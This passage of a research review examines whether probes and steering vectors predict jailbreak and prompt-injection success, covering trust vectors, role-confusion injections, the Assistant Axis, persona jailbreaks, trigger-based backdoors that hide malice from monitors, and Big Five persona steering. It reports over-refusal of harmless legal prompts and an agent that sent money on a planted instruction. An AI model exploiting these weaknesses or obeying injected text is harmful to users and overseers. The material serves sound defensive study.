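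The two-dataset control is a good idea, but it removes less than it seems to. The probes read the activation at the end of the user's last message, before the assistant's final reply. A language model's activations depend only on the text so far, so the earlier turns can affect them but a refusal in the final reply cannot. At that point, Llama may already be likely to help the trustworthy user and refuse the manipulative one, whatever reply the script supplies next. If so, a probe trained on either dataset would learn something about the model's own tendency to refuse. The assistant's earlier replies might also be warmer to the trustworthy users, and a probe could pick that up.

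The researcher chose the layers and steering strengths by a rough manual search and gave the trust vectors a different multiplier from the refusal direction. Comparing their power fairly would require matching the size of the disturbance each causes. Every training scenario also had room for a plausible professional reason, so the vector may represent a scientific or educational setting as much as a trustworthy person. Most importantly for prediction, the experiment did not examine unsteered variation. The researcher could have scored ordinary conversations by their projection onto the trust vector and checked whether the high scorers got more harmful answers.

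Lasnier and colleagues avoided the overlap between trust and compliance by using 2,000 pairs of replies in which both replies help the user. They found a vector for each layer by optimisation, rather than reading a direction off the activations, so that adding the vector makes the trusting reply more probable and subtracting it makes that reply less probable. On 200 held-out conversations, adding and subtracting the vectors shifted replies in the expected direction in all six models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

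The researchers trained one set of vectors to act on the user's message and another to act on the reply as the model writes it. Both worked about equally well, but the cosine similarity between them was low. There may be no single trust direction to measure, and a score based on one set could miss what the other changes. Because they optimised the vectors for their effect, the results do not show how much the model's trust varies between ordinary users.

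The same vectors can affect what a model does with text from other sources. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B was working as an agent with access to tools, and a list of bank transactions contained a planted instruction to send money. When the researchers turned trust down, the model pointed out the instruction, ignored it and finished the user's task, but when they turned trust up, it sent the money. They had added the vectors to tool outputs as well as to the user's messages, so the example concerns trust in whatever the agent reads.

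### Why claims of good intent often fail

Steering models towards a trustworthy user makes them more willing to answer, but Llama 2 13B did not usually become more willing when users described themselves as trustworthy. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculate that the model is sceptical of people who advertise their own virtues. There is a simpler possible explanation, since the descriptions also increased refusals of harmless requests in their control, for good and bad personas alike. The model may have refused more often just because a hundred sentences of self-description are an unusual way to introduce a question.

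Shorter claims can also make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime. Introducing the user as a defence lawyer or as counsel to a national supreme court made refusals between 2 and 20 times as common. The increase was significant in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B. Qwen3 8B hardly ever refused, with or without the claim. In Gemma and Apertus, a polite claim of legal authority caused more refusals than an explicit instruction to ignore the usual restrictions.

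Some of the models also showed the effect on real documents. When asked to extract key information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments in English, Llama refused 18.8% of the time with no introduction and 69.0% with the supreme court introduction. Gemma and Qwen almost never refused. Kucherenko and colleagues point to a similar result in cybersecurity, where stating that the user had authorisation increased refusals. Because the introductions in their own study all concerned the law, the result does not show whether the models distrust claims of authority or react to the extra mention of courts and crime.

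Context can still make a model more willing to help if it gives the request an innocent purpose. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a small test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked phone. The model refused 62% of the requests without context. It refused 33% when the user gave an innocent reason, such as having forgotten the passcode to their own phone, and 71% when the user gave a harmful one, such as wanting to read an ex-partner's messages.

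Giving a reason for a request does not make a model more likely to comply if the request remains as objectionable as before. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with scientific misconduct. Adding the requester's personal motivation raised the refusal rate from 55% to 63%. The models refused requests framed around improving the quality of a document about 7 percentage points less often than other requests.

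These results suggest a difference between a statement about the user's character and a fact that makes the request legitimate. Someone who claims to obey the law and then asks how to steal an identity gives the model a claim it cannot check and a good reason to doubt it. Steering adds something like the conclusion that the user means well, without the user having to make a suspicious claim. This explanation fits the evidence but is not yet established. A direct test would measure the projection onto a trust vector after a user declares good intentions. If the projection stays low, the declaration has not changed the model's representation of trust. If it rises and the model still refuses, something other than trust is determining the refusal.

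The Qwen2.5-1.5B test also gives limited evidence on how an unsteered signal relates to refusal. It used the difference between activations in the innocent and harmful contexts as an intent direction and projected the 24 requests without context onto it. In the deeper layers, the requests the model refused fell on the harmful side (from −5 to −20), and those it answered fell on the innocent side (from +3 to +16). The steering experiments leave out this kind of natural variation. But the model was very small, and there were only 24 requests. The intent direction may also be partly a refusal direction, since the model refused far more often in the harmful contexts than in the innocent ones.

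### Role probes and prompt injection

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests prediction more extensively. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other text that the model reads while working. The model should treat such text as information, not as orders. The paper checks whether it does by measuring which speaker the model attributes the text to.

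Chat models receive a conversation as one long run of text, with tags that mark which parts come from the system prompt, the user, a tool, or the model's own reasoning and replies. These roles carry different amounts of authority. To find out how a model represents them, Ye and colleagues took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in each kind of tag. They then trained a probe to identify the role from the activation at each token:

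$$P(\text{role}=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot x+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot x+b_j}}$$

The probability the probe assigns to the user role is the passage's "Userness", and the other roles have corresponding scores. Because the wording is identical across roles, the probe can learn only how the tags affect the activations, not that users ask questions or that tools return data. This controls for content much more tightly than the trust probes did, since trustworthy and untrustworthy users say different things.

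The probes nevertheless responded to style when Ye and colleagues applied them to real conversations. In gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning in a chat about gardening scored 85% on the reasoning role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when tags marked the whole conversation as coming from the user. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, user messages still scored 76 to 88% on the user role after the researchers relabelled them as tool output. The models' internal representation of the speaker seems to depend more on a text's style than on its label.

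Ye and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict which attacks succeed. One set of 626 jailbreak attempts contained passages written to resemble the model's own reasoning and versions that made the same argument in ordinary prose. The attempts with the lowest scores for the reasoning role succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. The plain versions had much lower scores and succeeded far less often, so part of this gap comes from the difference between the two styles. Comparing attempts within each style would be a stricter test of the probe.

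The second set is more informative because the harmful command never changed. Ye and colleagues placed one command to leak a file in web pages, using 212 framings that varied the formatting and the claimed speaker. They ran 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b as an agent and computed the average Userness of the command alone. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

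Framings that claim to come from the user might just be better attacks, whatever the probe measures. A logistic regression that took account of the claimed role still found a strong effect of Userness, with a coefficient of 6.01 and a standard error of 1.30. At that value, an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8:

$$e^{6.01\times 0.1}\approx 1.8$$

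So the score held information beyond the claimed role before the model wrote anything. The role probes also had some success outside attacks. In 160 prompts where the system prompt and the user gave gpt-oss-20b conflicting instructions, the ratio of the system and user scores predicted whose instructions the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a baseline that used text length.

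Claiming a role worked here, whereas claiming good character often failed in the experiments on user personas. High Userness means the model represents a text as coming from its user, which gives the text authority even if nothing suggests that the user is honest. The role results therefore support the idea that a model's picture of the speaker can predict successful attacks, but they are not evidence for a trust vector.

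Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, independently tested role probes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They scored how much the untrusted text resembled a system prompt, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured how much it resembled a user's message. For each model, Gupta and Tembey compared 2,000 injection attempts with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format.

| Model | AUROC, successful attacks against harmless prompts | AUROC, failed attacks against harmless prompts |
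|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.802 | 0.757 |

In both models, the role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, while a detector trained to recognise injections was better at detecting failed attacks. In Qwen, the injection detector scored 0.898 on failed attacks and 0.637 on successful ones, perhaps because injections that are easy to recognise are also easy to resist.

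These figures compare attacks with harmless prompts, while a forecast of success has to tell successful attacks from failed ones. A rough conversion is possible if the scores in all three groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUROC for success against failure is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{success}})-\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{failure}})\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the two values of *A* are those in the table. This gives about 0.72 for Qwen and 0.56 for Gemma, so the probe would be moderately useful in one model and barely better than chance in the other.

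Even those estimates may be too high, because Gupta and Tembey strengthened their test set by replacing some failed attacks with new versions that succeeded (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma). The new versions added text that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, which could raise a score for resembling a system prompt. They made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, yet the role probe still separated successful attacks from failed ones only slightly.

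## How the model's own persona relates to harmful answers

Some jailbreaks change how the model represents its user. Many role-play attacks instead try to change the model's own persona by asking it to speak as someone who would never refuse.

Researchers have two main measures of a model's persona. A persona vector tracks a single trait, such as malice or flattery. The Assistant Axis tracks how far a model has moved from its default character as a helpful assistant. A model's position on the Assistant Axis in one turn correlates moderately with its answers to harmful questions in the next, which is the best evidence that either measure predicts harmful answers. The larger and better-known effects come from experiments that altered the model's activations.

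### Extracting a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method starts from a trait's name and a short description. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) later applied a version of it to 240 traits, using a second language model to write five pairs of instructions, 40 questions and a scoring guide for each trait. One instruction in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. For impoliteness, the first might ask for harsh replies and the second for respectful ones. The questions give the trait a chance to appear without asking for it, and a judge model uses the guide to score each reply from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present).

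The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers average its activations over the tokens of its replies, then subtract the average for the opposite of the trait from the average for the trait. The refusal direction is computed the same way, except that its activations come from the end of the prompt instead of the reply. A persona vector for malice therefore captures the state of a model that is already writing malicious text, and a high projection during a harmful answer does not show that the answer was predictable. To predict the answer, researchers have to measure the projection earlier, at the end of the prompt or in a previous turn.

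### Extracting the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers also collected 1,200 replies from each model in its ordinary character.

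A judge model sorted the role-play replies by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. A model that still called itself an AI, for instance, had not taken it on fully. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply tokens to get one vector per role, and used the fully role-playing vectors to calculate the axis:

$$a=\mu_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mu_r$$

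Here $\mu_r$ is the vector for role *r*, and *R* is the number of roles. A high projection onto *a* means the model is close to its default character.

The idea for this axis came from a principal component analysis of the role vectors, which finds the direction along which they vary most, then further directions at right angles to it. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default character lay almost at the end of this component but well inside the range of the other components. At the middle layer of each model, the first component and the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71.

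The axis seems to represent more than a learned tendency to refuse. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has no chat training, and found almost the same first component (a cosine similarity of 0.93). Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant end of the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Safety training may have taught the models to associate refusal with a group of characters they had already learned from human writing.

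### Drift and harmful answers in the next turn

Lu and colleagues use the term "persona drift" for a fall in a model's projection onto the axis during a conversation. They had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near their default character when helping with coding and writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

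To test whether drift correlates with harmful answers, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They recorded the projection of each reply, then continued from every opening with 440 harmful questions, one per conversation. The further a model was from the Assistant end after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

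This is the strongest predictive result for the axis. The researchers measured the signal before any harmful request and built the axis without data on harmful answers. The result addresses the context version of the question, in which the request stays the same and the model's state varies. But the correlations of 0.52 and 0.39 account for only about 27% and 15% of the variation in harm rates between openings.

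Much of the remaining variation depends on which character the model has moved towards. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. In this test, openings with a high projection, near the Assistant end, very rarely led to harm, but a low projection did not reliably indicate whether the answer would be harmful.

The words of the role prompt might predict harmful answers as well as the axis does. Anyone who knows that a model has been told to play a demon would expect more harmful answers without looking at its activations. The paper's main text does not compare the axis with a classifier given only the prompt, but its drift experiment suggests that such a classifier would do well. In that experiment, embeddings of each user message from a separate small model explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the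 next reply fell on the axis. The correlation is also less certain than the sample size suggests, because the 2,750 openings come from only 275 roles and are far from independent.

### Steering against persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks directly. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from a public collection that covers 44 kinds of harm. The personas are characters likely to comply with the request, such as an extremist asked about disrupting businesses. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3 and 88.5% with one.

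Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers, while refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama 3.3 70B, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism before steering and boycotts after it. Steering away from the Assistant end raised the attack success rate slightly. This effect may have been weaker partly because most of the attacks already worked.

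These results concern controlling the model's behavior through steering, and the main text does not report whether successful attempts had lower projections than failed ones before any steering. One could check this with the same data, because at these success rates roughly 130 to 380 of the 1,100 attempts must have failed in each model, which is enough to calculate an AUROC.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a single conversation in which Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information. Its projection started far from the Assistant end, and it answered one unethical question after another. As the user moved on to practical explanations, the projection returned to the normal range. In half of the runs, Qwen then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport. This fits the idea that harmful answers depend on the current persona, but the passport question was also on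 a different subject, which could explain the refusals.

### Activation capping and its costs

Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that were normal to begin with. Activation capping only intervenes when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3*v* and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, *h* stays the same.

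Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in the 912,000 replies they had used to map the personas. They found they had to cap several layers at once, and chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. If the attack success rate started between 65 and 89%, it would have fallen to between about 26 and 35%.

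Capping did not clearly lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. None of these tests measures how well a model writes fiction or plays a harmless character, the abilities most at risk when an intervention holds the model near its default persona. The threshold is also close to the ordinary assistant's average projection, so the cap must alter many normal replies. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly by their effect on the persona jailbreaks, so the 60% figure probably somewhat overstates how well capping works against new attacks.

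Capping is better evidence of a causal role than ablation, because it moves the projection to a value the model often reaches without intervention. The drop in harmful answers suggests that being far from the default character helps persona jailbreaks succeed, but it does not show that the projection predicts which attempts will work.

Drift can also accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the published axis and cap to four versions of Qwen3-32B adapted to different descriptions of AI users. All four had drifted from the original model along the axis, but capping the drift did not change how much they endorsed the picture of the world they had been given.

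### Independent tests of the axis

*The Assistant Vector*, by the independent tester Spiritual Spell (2026), reports that capping backfired in Llama 3.3 70B, which answered a harmful request with the cap and refused it without. The evidence is mainly one conversation in a public demonstration whose outputs varied from run to run. In the report's figures, the capped and uncapped versions were also at about the same point on the axis when their answers diverged, so a difference in persona is unlikely to explain the different answers.

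Lu and colleagues tested the cap on attacks that give the model a new character. An attack that exploits the model's helpfulness might still work without moving it from the Assistant end of the axis. Steering a model to be more helpful can weaken its safeguards. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering Llama-2-7B-Chat to be more compliant raised the success rate of one automated attack from 77 to 95%. Even steering it to produce a particular data format raised the success rate of a different attack from 20 to 26%. The Assistant Axis may partly represent the same willingness to help, so the cap needs to be tested on other kinds of attack.

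Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) carried out a much better partial replication in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from just 30 roles and 50 questions, and the English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two runs of their own procedure agreed about as closely (0.969). The axis is therefore easy to reproduce, at least in this model with roles and questions drawn from the same lists.

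Yoo and colleagues then paired one well-known role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear, useful help with the harmful request in 51.1% of cases. Steering towards the Assistant end, at the strongest setting reported, lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. This matches the original finding, in which steering away also had the weaker effect.

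The axis changed with the language. Across 30 languages other than English, its cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The default persona lay above the English threshold for capping only in English, so in every other language the cap would alter the model's normal behaviour even without a jailbreak attempt. Yoo and colleagues did not test how capping affects harmful answers in those languages.

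Qwen's default persona lay further from the English Assistant end in languages that are rarer on the web. Earlier work had found that jailbreaks succeed more often in such languages, so the researchers asked whether the model's activations move less from the default when it gives harmful answers in them. During fully harmful answers, the activations moved by an average of 8.0% of the typical activation length in widely used languages and 5.7% in rare ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and each average covers only two or three languages.

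This analysis left out the failed attempts. The jailbreak text and the requests were the same, and the success rate was near 50%, so the experiment was almost ideal for testing whether the projection separates success from failure. The researchers also averaged the activations over the harmful answers themselves, but to forecast success they would have needed to read the activations before the reply.

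### Models fine-tuned to have a bad character

A prompt gives a model a persona for one conversation, but training can make the change last. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to be malicious, flattering or prone to making things up. They collected ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and had GPT-5 write 6,000 answers per subject in each character.

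The researchers then tried jailbreaks written to suit each character, using 100 harmful requests. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer contained help that someone could act on.

| Model | Malicious | Flattering | Fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 81% | 45% | 81% |

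These are very large changes, and the original models faced the same jailbreaks. Fine-tuning left general knowledge almost intact for at least the malicious character, so a loss of ability cannot explain the effect in that case. But fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards. Showing that the character matters would require testing the same jailbreaks on copies of the models fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary answers. Su and colleagues fine-tuned copies on incorrect advice for other experiments but do not report the ASR of those copies in this comparison. The high rates for the fabricating character also make it less clear that the character is the cause, because inventing facts has no obvious connection with willingness to cause harm.

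In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models to show the bad character only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Jailbreaks succeeded 44 to 95% of the time when the trigger was present, but without it the models refused 92 to 97% of harmful requests. The projection onto the persona vector for malice also stayed near its normal level without the trigger, so a developer who measured it only on ordinary prompts would have missed the vulnerability.

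Su and colleagues also report that successful jailbreaks activate the malicious persona. They projected each response's average activation in the malicious version of Qwen2.5-14B onto the persona vector for malice. Responses to successful jailbreaks had much higher projections than responses to failed attempts.

The comparison is weak because the two groups came from different prompts. The successful attempts used a jailbreak written to suit the malicious character, while the failed ones were harmful requests without that framing. Suppose the framing always raises the projection from 1 to 5, whether or not the model helps. The successes would then average 5 and the failures 1, even though the projection could not distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The trigger experiment has the same problem, because all its successes and none of its failures had the trigger.

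The researchers also took the projection from the answer. A successful jailbreak produces a malicious answer and a failed one produces a refusal, and the persona vector is designed to separate malicious replies from benign ones. The difference in projection could therefore reflect what the model had just written, rather than anything that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed.

Su and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. The attack success rate of 81% implies that about 19 of the 100 jailbreaks against the malicious Qwen model failed. Comparing these failures with the successes would hold the framing constant, and using activations from the end of the prompt would ensure that the measurement precedes the answer. Nineteen failures would give only a rough estimate, but more requests could easily enlarge the sample.

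Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, show how to match the groups. They put many harmful requests into the same role-play text and kept only those the model refused without the role-play. They divided these requests by whether the role-play overcame the refusal. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured how much the model's activations differed between the two just before the reply.

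The role-play weakened this difference across three model families. Where both groups could be compared, the difference was weaker for requests that got past the refusal than for those the model still refused. Both groups had the same framing and were measured before the reply began, so neither problem with the Qwen comparison applies. But Chowdhury and colleagues compared group averages, which don't predict the outcome of a single request. Their signal also tracks the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than the model's persona.

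### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Su and colleagues built on research into emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wang, la Tour and colleagues traced this effect to changes in the model's persona. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Several features that changed corresponded to kinds of bad character. One, which they called the toxic persona feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could also be used to predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned.

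This research comes closer than most persona research to the model version of the question. Copies of one model fine-tuned on different data probably keep roughly the same internal coordinates, so researchers can compare a feature's activity across them more safely than across unrelated models. But the outcome measured was misaligned behaviour in general, which appeared without a jailbreak. A copy could give sinister answers to everyday questions and still be no easier to jailbreak than another copy. Testing the link would require measuring the feature in many fine-tuned copies on ordinary prompts, and measuring each copy's attack success rate under a fixed set of attacks.

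Results from one model may not carry over to others. Su and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on incorrect advice taken from the OpenAI study and found almost no misalignment, although they defined it narrowly, as clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

### One direction under different personas

A single direction can also have different effects depending on which persona is active, as Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a study of which tasks models prefer. They repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks, scored each task from these choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

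Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma 500 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each, with a reply carrying out the task already filled in. In Gemma's default persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless versions. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the same text scored the harmful tasks lower under both personas. The reversal therefore seems to reflect the persona Gemma had adopted, not just the text.

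The effect of steering along the probe's direction also depended on the persona. Steering made Gemma's evil persona more evil and its contrarian persona more contrarian. In the default persona, it changed the model's stance and willingness to do things but did not make the model measurably more evil. Steering along this direction could also override refusals of harmful prompts.

For predicting jailbreaks, this means that the same projection may deserve a different reading in each persona. One way to allow for this is a logistic regression with an interaction term:

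$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful answer})}{1-P(\text{harmful answer})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 e+\beta_3\,s\,e$$

Here *s* is the projection, and *e* is 1 when an evil persona is active and 0 in the default persona. Raising *s* by one unit multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $\exp(\beta_1)$ in the default persona and by $\exp(\beta_1+\beta_3)$ in the evil one. If β₁ is 0 and β₃ is 2, a one-unit increase leaves the odds unchanged in the default persona but multiplies them by about 7.4 in the evil one. If most conversations in a sample used the default persona, the overall correlation between *s* and harmful answers would be close to zero, and a researcher might wrongly discard the projection as a predictor.

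A signal calibrated on the default persona may not keep its meaning when a jailbreak changes the persona. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's default persona, and it predicted the preferences of every other prompted persona better than assuming that they matched the assistant's. For the evil persona, however, the correlation was only 0.24. In Qwen-3.5-122B, probes did not transfer at all between the default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Steering along the probe direction also had no comparable effect in Qwen, so the evidence for persona-dependent steering comes only from Gemma.

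The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but a model playing an angel can be as far from that character as one playing a demon. This could explain some of the scatter in Lu and colleagues' results. A persona vector for malice might distinguish the two roles, so combining it with the Assistant Axis could predict harmful answers better than either does alone, provided that researchers take both measurements before the answer begins.

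## Why the same personality trait can raise or lower risk

Ordinary personality traits with no obvious connection to harm, such as being organised or anxious, also change how often models answer harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether each trait has a fixed effect. When a system prompt describes the trait and the harmful requests are plain, the traits rank in a similar order of risk in different models. The order changes when researchers produce the trait by steering the model's activations instead, and often when they add a jailbreak.

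### The Big Five and the first claims

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology. The five traits, each with a high and a low pole, are openness (imagination and curiosity), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and anger).

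The first claim that some traits make models easier to jailbreak came from a study that used a different scheme, the Myers-Briggs types. In *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried three attacks on 16 versions of Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned to have one of the 16 types. Versions with more extraversion, intuition or feeling were easier to jailbreak. Extraversion made a difference of 1.5, 10.5 and 15.9 percentage points under the three attacks. The researchers suggest that feeling types are more agreeable and therefore more accommodating.

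This is weak evidence that a personality trait has a fixed effect on risk. All 16 versions came from one base model, and they differ in everything they learned from fine-tuning, not only in personality. Zhang and colleagues warn that the correlation may not be causal.

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted models with adjectives for the Big Five personality traits. Telling GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and Llama-4 Maverick to be extremely careless, lazy and irresponsible cut their scores on safety benchmarks by 20 to 40 percentage points. Their general knowledge scores also fell substantially, so the models may have been playing someone who gets answers wrong. That explanation fits less well for a persona low in conscientiousness and agreeableness and high in neuroticism, which cut scores on everyday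 moral judgements by 26 points in GPT-4.1 and 22 in Llama-3-70B, but general knowledge scores by less than 3. However, these benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, which don't measure whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### Twenty-five personas, prompted and steered

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, measured harmful answers directly. They wrote 25 personas: ten with a single trait set high or low, ten with combinations of traits, four based on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, and one neutral. They gave four models about 380 harmful requests on eight subjects and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the replies. They added no jailbreak to the requests, so only the persona could weaken the models' safeguards.

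The researchers gave each model its persona in three ways. The first was a system prompt of about 50 words. The second added five harmless sample conversations in character. The third was steering, with a vector for each trait computed from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences and scaled to length 1. For a persona with several traits, they added the vectors together:

$$x' = x+\alpha\sum_t d_t\,\hat v_t$$

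Here $\hat v_t$ is the vector for trait *t*, and $d_t$ is +1 for the high pole and −1 for the low pole. The main experiment set α to 1 and steered eight layers.

| Model | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

These attack success rates are averages over the 24 personas other than the neutral one. Steering produced by far the highest rate in Llama, while prompting produced the highest rate in the other three models.

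When system prompts set the personas, their order of risk was similar across models. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, but the 0.96 was between the two sizes of Qwen3.5, and pairs from different families reached at most 0.76. Across the models, the low-conscientiousness persona had an attack success rate of 35 to 47%, compared with 3 to 11% for the neutral persona.

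The risk a trait adds can depend on the persona's other traits, even when the ranking of personas is stable. In Gemma, a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness had an ASR of 12%, and one that was only low in neuroticism had 14.5%. Combining all three traits gave 48%, and both Qwen models showed a similar jump. The wording of a persona also matters. The manipulative and narcissistic personas have identical Big Five profiles, but their ASRs were 51% and 40% in Gemma, and 24% and 35% in Llama.

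The most surprising result is that steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a conscientious, agreeable persona gave an attack success rate of 81.8%, the highest of all, while a system prompt for the same persona gave 3.7%, about the same as the neutral persona's. When a user asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted model refused and the steered model listed strategies. The careless persona showed the opposite pattern, with a rate of 41% when prompted and 30% when steered.

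The conscientious, agreeable persona came first only narrowly, since steering towards high openness gave 81.0%. The reversal is also only a tendency. Across all 24 personas, the rank correlation between prompted and steered ASR in Llama was −0.37, which could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

### Whether the steering was simply too strong

Li and colleagues tested whether steering looks more dangerous only because it imposes the persona more forcefully. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward five of the personas at five strengths. At the weakest, α = 0.25, the average ASR was only 11%, yet the order of the personas was almost the reverse of their order under prompting (a rank correlation of −0.90). At the strongest, α = 2, the correlation was −0.50. The conscientious, agreeable persona was not safer than the careless one at any of the five strengths.

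They also matched the strength of the visible personality. A judge model rated how strongly each trait showed in replies to 50 everyday prompts, and α = 1 came closest to the effect of the system prompts. At that setting, the rate for the conscientious, agreeable persona still rose from 3.8% to 81.8%, while the rate for the neutral persona stayed near 4%.

These tests make it unlikely that an exaggerated personality explains the result. But a prompted persona and a steered one can be equally strong while the model is in quite different internal states. Steering moved Llama's activations three to five times as far from their normal position as prompting did, and it moved them in a different direction. In layers 21 to 23, activations from prompted and steered versions of the same persona had cosine similarities as low as 0.13 to 0.20.

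### Alignment with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues propose that steering towards a trait is dangerous when the trait's vector points away from the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientiousness vector points away from it most strongly, and only the neuroticism vector points towards it.

| Trait | Steered ASR, high pole | Steered ASR, low pole | Difference (points) | Average cosine with refusal |
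|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | +47.7 | −0.164 |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | +27.0 | −0.105 |
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | +40.3 | −0.090 |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | −14.5 | −0.025 |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | −53.8 | +0.079 |

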